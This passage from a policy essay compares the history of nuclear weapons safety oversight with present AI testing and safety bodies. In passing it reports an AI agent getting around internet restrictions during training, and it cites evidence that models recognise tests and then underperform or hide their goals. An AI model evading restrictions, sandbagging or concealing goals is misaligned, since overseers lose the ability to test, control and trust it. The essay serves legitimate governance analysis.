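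The two versions seem to have had a similar fault, so it is not obvious why OpenAI released one and held back the other. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse. The company may also have become more cautious because one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. Without a published standard that applied to both models, outsiders can only guess. OpenAI could also reverse its decision without anyone else's approval.

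### The Pentagon as tester and customer

A government that buys AI for its own use can refuse a system without a new law. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check how weapons perform in realistic conditions, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon programme normally cannot go into full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. This rule is much closer to a power to delay than anything CAISI has. However, a subscription to a commercial AI model is not a major weapon programme, so the rule may not apply to it.

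In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said the office had been doing redundant work. Some duplication was likely because the armed services run their own tests, but they also want the systems they are testing. The cut came as the department was buying more AI.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office publishes guidance on testing AI and also promotes its use throughout the department. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed this office under Michael, who now also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Autonomous weapons have a separate safeguard under a 2023 directive. Senior officials, all from the department seeking the weapons, must review certain designs before development and again before the weapons enter service.

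Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The Defense Department has already used its power as a customer against Anthropic. In a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department imposed a severe penalty by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The NSA, which decides which new models the government should examine before release, is part of the same department.

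## Which lessons carry over to AI safety bodies

The Defense Department once pressed the laboratories to provide nuclear weapons that were always ready, and it now buys AI. The pressures look similar, but the same remedies may not work for AI. Scholars have compared AI with nuclear weapons for about a decade, mostly to ask how countries might control AI, and they disagree about how useful the comparison is.

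### Scholars on the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb, and others study deterrence, arms control or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what is unlikely to work. For example, many scholars doubt that an AI version of the Agency could monitor fast-changing software the way inspectors monitor uranium.

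Newer studies of safety regulation within a country mostly examine civilian reactors and industries such as aviation and medicines. The review describes no study devoted to the boards and departments that tried to prevent accidental detonations. Reactor regulators resemble AI safety bodies more closely in that they oversee private companies. But the weapons programme's safety staff had to argue with people who could say national survival was at stake, as American officials now do when they warn of falling behind in AI.

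Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. AI development is spread across many companies and countries. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. The same model can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, whereas a country can run a power reactor without making bomb material. These differences are strong objections to any plan for stopping the spread of AI, but much weaker objections to comparing nuclear and AI safety reviewers. Klyman and Piliero themselves want companies to rigorously assess risks in secure facilities before releasing advanced models.

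In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where that line lay. She thinks history offers lessons but not detailed plans to follow.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for AI oversight that borrows from nuclear bodies. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a scenario in which the United States government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. She interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features, without taking a position on whether the government should start such a project.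 A single project would end competition between American companies, so her recommendations only partly apply to bodies that test private companies' models.

The nuclear record also has limits as evidence. Hatz reports other scholars' warning that nuclear history is a single case and that its records may be biased. The history of the safety organisations has both problems. It comes from one country, and no accidental nuclear explosion happened before or after the reforms, so nobody can show that a particular reform prevented one. Much of the history also comes from Stevens and Peurifoy, who had campaigned for one side. They had more reason to remember the officials who ignored them than to record a safety proposal that deserved to fail. Both men have since died, and many documents that might support the other side remain classified.

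### How AI differs from a nuclear weapon

Government contractors built nuclear weapons to the armed services' requirements, whereas private companies develop most AI models, deciding for themselves what to build and selling it to the public. A government safety official therefore cannot rely on a position like Peurifoy's, whose signature mattered because Sandia supplied the electrical system for every weapon. Private ownership weakens any lesson that depends on authority inside the programme. It also makes a tester's dependence on goodwill a more serious problem, because the company owns what the tester needs to examine.

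AI models also change within months, and a company can alter one after releasing it. Stan Spray's group spent three years burning and crushing weapon parts. An AI tester who took that long would be studying a model that hardly anyone still used. This makes detailed research on a single system less valuable. But rules agreed in advance become more valuable, because nobody has time to negotiate a new standard for each release.

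Everyone in the weapons programme agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion was unacceptable, and one would have been unmistakable. An AI model can fail in many ways, from helping somebody make a weapon to attacking a computer outside its assigned task, and people disagree about which failures are serious. A weapon's circuit board also chars at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that AI models can recognise a test and may then deliberately underperform or conceal their goals.

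AI is easier to test than warheads in one respect, because a tester can run the same model thousands of times, while nobody could put three million warheads through fires. If a model completes 3,000 independent runs without attacking anything outside its task, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such attacks is below about one in 1,000 runs. This holds only if real use resembles the test, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

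Finally, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it for every user at once. By contrast, work on the Mark 28 bomb began ten years after Glenn Fowler's letter. Quick withdrawal weakens the case for approval before release, but it is not always possible. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer releases it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. Somebody also has to order the withdrawal, and the order to withdraw the SRAM-A took more than fifteen years to come.

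The table shows who has drawn each of the six lessons and where it is only an inference from the history.

| Lesson | Who draws it from the nuclear record | Who applies it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authority before deployment achieves more than later objections | inference from the cases | Hastings-Woodhouse; in part Klyman and Piliero |
| Assessors need independence and technical knowledge | Stevens | Hastings-Woodhouse; studies reviewed by Hatz |
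| A threshold fixed in advance protects safety in bargaining | inference from the Safeguard dispute | Hastings-Woodhouse and studies reviewed by Hatz want thresholds, but mainly to control risk |
| Assessors need full incident reports | Peurifoy; in part Donnell | studies reviewed by Hatz |
| Dissent must reach someone who will answer for an accident | Moe and Drell | Hastings-Woodhouse, in part |
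| Dependence on goodwill softens warnings | Schlosser | inference |

### Authority before deployment

Peurifoy got ENDS into nearly every new weapon by refusing to sign the release of designs that lacked it, but he and his allies did not get the last of the old missiles they worried about taken off alert until 1990. An AI safety body would have equivalent power if companies needed its approval before training or releasing a powerful model. No American or British testing body has this power.

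Hastings-Woodhouse proposes it for her imagined project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and developers would need its approval at four points:

- before the main training run;
- after that run, before further training to refine the model;
- before anyone used the model inside the project;
- before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each time, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The board would need more than a simple majority to let them continue. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing its members much as the President appoints those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but she rejects that board's advisory role and prefers the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors.

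The nuclear record best supports the earliest checkpoint, because Peurifoy's rule applied before his designers started work, whereas Sandia objected to the B61-5's safety rules after the bomb existed.

Companies could reply that software is different because they can correct its faults after release, which is a good argument for releasing models whose likely failures are minor and easy to reverse. Ordinary users also find problems that a small team of testers would miss, so holding a model back delays the discovery of its faults as well as its benefits. These are poor reasons to publish a model that anyone can download, or to give an agent control of important systems. Customers also build their work around a model, which makes withdrawing it more disruptive than delaying it would have been.

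Testing may even do harm if the testing body has no power to refuse a system. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, in which investment in safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A company has a similar temptation to deploy early if it can advertise a government test that it cannot fail.

### Independence with technical knowledge

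Stevens thought assessors needed both independence and deep technical knowledge, and he ranked knowledge higher. The example of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board only partly supports his ranking. None of its first five members had worked on weapon development or production, and their experience of nuclear safety came from reactors and nuclear fuel. In 1993 the Board turned to the plants that assemble and dismantle weapons, and Stevens worried that reactor safety methods would replace Sandia's.

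But Stevens also credits the Board with ending a deadlock. Specialists in the Department of Energy and its laboratories could not agree on new safety standards, and the Board's recommendation put pressure on them. In 1996 the department adopted standards similar to those Sandia had supported. The Board was made up of outsiders who knew little about weapons, but it helped Sandia's proposal when Sandia's own experts could not get it through.

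An AI safety body needs people who can design demanding tests and do not depend on the developer. Several studies in Hatz's review call for deep expertise inside the public regulator. In one of them, Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors could examine a company's governance and security, while a public body takes a direct part in the model evaluations that matter most for safety.

Qualified board members are hard to find and to identify. AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models, and there is no agreed standard for who counts as an expert on AI's largest risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and would therefore choose board members for their specific understanding of such risks. But the survey also found that familiarity with these ideas strongly predicted how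 people saw the risk, so a board chosen this way might consist mostly of people who were already worried, and companies could dismiss it as biased.

Sandia answered that charge best with evidence that other engineers could check, such as Spray's charred plastic. An AI tester can publish its methods, or show them to another qualified team if publication would let developers train their models to pass the tests. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire specialists, but keeping them may be harder, as Sandia found with its safety advisers.

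### A threshold fixed in advance

Carl Walske had set the original limit on accidental detonation, so he saw in 1972 that the Army had loosened it for its Safeguard missiles. AI companies have written thresholds of their own, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability. Some studies in Hatz's review go further and recommend that developers prove risks stay below limits set beforehand. Reactor designers in the United States already have to do this, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, by showing that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

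Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI. Engineers have data on how often pumps and valves fail, but not on how often models escape human control. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers cannot yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A precise limit might reward whoever produced the most convenient estimate.

Walske's limit was still useful, although nobody could verify it either. An AI threshold could also use a result that testers can observe, such as how often a model attacks systems outside its task in a standard set of runs, instead of a probability of disaster.

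Crossing the threshold should also have a fixed consequence that the developer is not free to change. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions after the model reached the company's highest cyber risk rating. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. Walske's limits applied to every laboratory, so none could win a contract by offering a looser limit. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that staff report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, which would give leaders time to prepare.

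An official threshold will probably be a compromise. Röhrlich writes that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons contain the measures governments would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

Richard Brodie proposed judging weapons on both how well they prevent accidents and how well they limit the effects of accidents. Strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, but the weapon's owners would then need a plan to correct the weakness. An AI safety standard could similarly assess a model's own behaviour together with the safeguards around it.

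Good safeguards could become an excuse for a badly behaved model. Brodie's opponents wanted every weapon to pass each part separately. That rule seems safer for a downloadable model, because users can remove its safeguards.

### Access to incident reports

Peurifoy worked on weapons for about twenty years before he read all the known accident reports, and they alarmed him. Donnell writes that Sandia learned from accidents, incidents and tests that it needed a robust approach to safety. An AI assessor would similarly need reports of cases in which a model caused harm or got around its restrictions, or nearly did either, including during training and testing.

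Companies could fairly object that the word "incident" is too vague. A popular model makes many mistakes every day, and a duty to report all of them would make the serious ones hard to find. A strict duty might also discourage companies from looking for faults they would then have to disclose.

Hatz's review includes Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which types of event they will report. This would make the duty to report clearer, but leaving the choice entirely to developers would repeat a problem from the nuclear weapons programme, where the armed services decided which accidents Peurifoy heard about. The government could set the categories after consulting companies and punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

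An AI safety body's list of incidents should include minor ones. The stray voltages in F-4 fighters never caused a nuclear explosion, but they were among Sandia's best evidence in the B61-5 dispute. AI developers should be able to supply better records than the Air Force could, because software can log every action an agent takes, while investigators had to work out what had happened inside a bomb from its wreckage. But the records will go out of date faster, because a fault in last year's model may not exist in this year's.

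Urgent reports have to reach senior officials quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that the United States created in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Old reports are useful only if people can find them. Spray planned a central collection of Sandia's nuclear safety documents. Stevens recalls that the Energy Secretary's office later asked him about Denmark's involvement in the Thule accident and that he directed the caller to the collection. Staff quickly found the right report, which saved the department an expensive investigation.

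### Someone who will answer for an accident

Sandia's warning about the SRAM-A made little progress until it reached Secretary Watkins. Gordon Moe said it had to reach "the right person who'd be feeling the heat". Sidney Drell told Congress in 1990 that people in the laboratories had been calling attention to the problems but had no effective way to bring them to the top.

Employees of AI companies or government testing bodies who think a model is unsafe are in a similar position today. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve their objections, not just pass them on. Her example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, employees could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and they could appeal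 the decision.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, but a pause of more than about an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that somebody could use this power for sabotage, but she expects the approval requirement to reduce the risk.

A private company may have nobody like Watkins. The chief executive can stop a release but may also have the most to gain from it, and no cabinet secretary is responsible for the model. A law could require a named executive or official to accept or reject serious safety objections in writing.

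Liability may also help. Hatz's review includes a study by Trout of nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. The law often also limits how much the operator has to pay, and copying that limit would give AI executives less reason to listen to a safety body.

Employees need legal protection too. American law protects some government contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a danger will be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the nature and timing of the risks. She suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would probably lead to more false alarms, but the present test could leave an employee unprotected until the danger was obvious.

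Dissenters also have to decide whether to stay in the organisation. Peurifoy stayed, and he later told Schlosser he regretted not being braver. Moe thought Peurifoy would have lost his security clearances and much of his access to information if he had resigned. He would also have lost his say over new designs.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, succeeded from outside the government. In the 1960s he campaigned against American biological weapons, taking his argument to the President through Henry Kissinger, a former neighbour at Harvard. The United States renounced the weapons in 1969. But Meselson had an easier task than Peurifoy because, by Meselson's account, the military had never liked biological weapons. AI companies badly want to keep their newest models, as the military wanted to keep its bombers on alert.

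### Dependence on goodwill

Schlosser writes that by the mid-1970s the weapons laboratories were competing for Defense Department contracts and reluctant to criticise their largest customer. Sandia's president softened the 1989 letter about the SRAM-A out of a similar concern about the Department of Energy. Peurifoy later wrote that, despite the military's opposition, his main disagreements over safety were with Sandia's senior managers and the civilian weapons agencies. Safety officials may therefore feel pressure from a customer mainly through superiors who want to protect the relationship.

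The American and British testing bodies do not sell their services to AI developers, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Nobody has shown that either body has softened a finding to keep its access, so this lesson is inferred from their incentives.

Two differences weaken it. A tester deals with several developers, so it can carry on with the others if one stops cooperating, whereas the weapons laboratories had one main customer. Voluntary access can also be very good. Britain's institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and a company legally forced to cooperate might have offered much less. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right to prompt access, and it still lost access to a good deal of information in 2026.

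When the Board was refused access, it could go to Congress with a list of the refusals and a statute that supported its complaint. A tester that relies on voluntary access would have no law to cite if it lost that access. The Board's legal right did not guarantee access, but it made it safer for the Board to speak frankly.

Governments can avoid some of this dependence by starting with the AI they buy. Stevens thought the best way to change the Defense Department's practices was for the civilian agency to improve its own operations first, as it did with weapon transport, and then encourage the military to do the same. A government that required thorough tests of the models it bought would have leverage, since a company that refused would lose the sale. Other customers might then ask for the same tests. Governments can also use this leverage against safety, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic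 shows.
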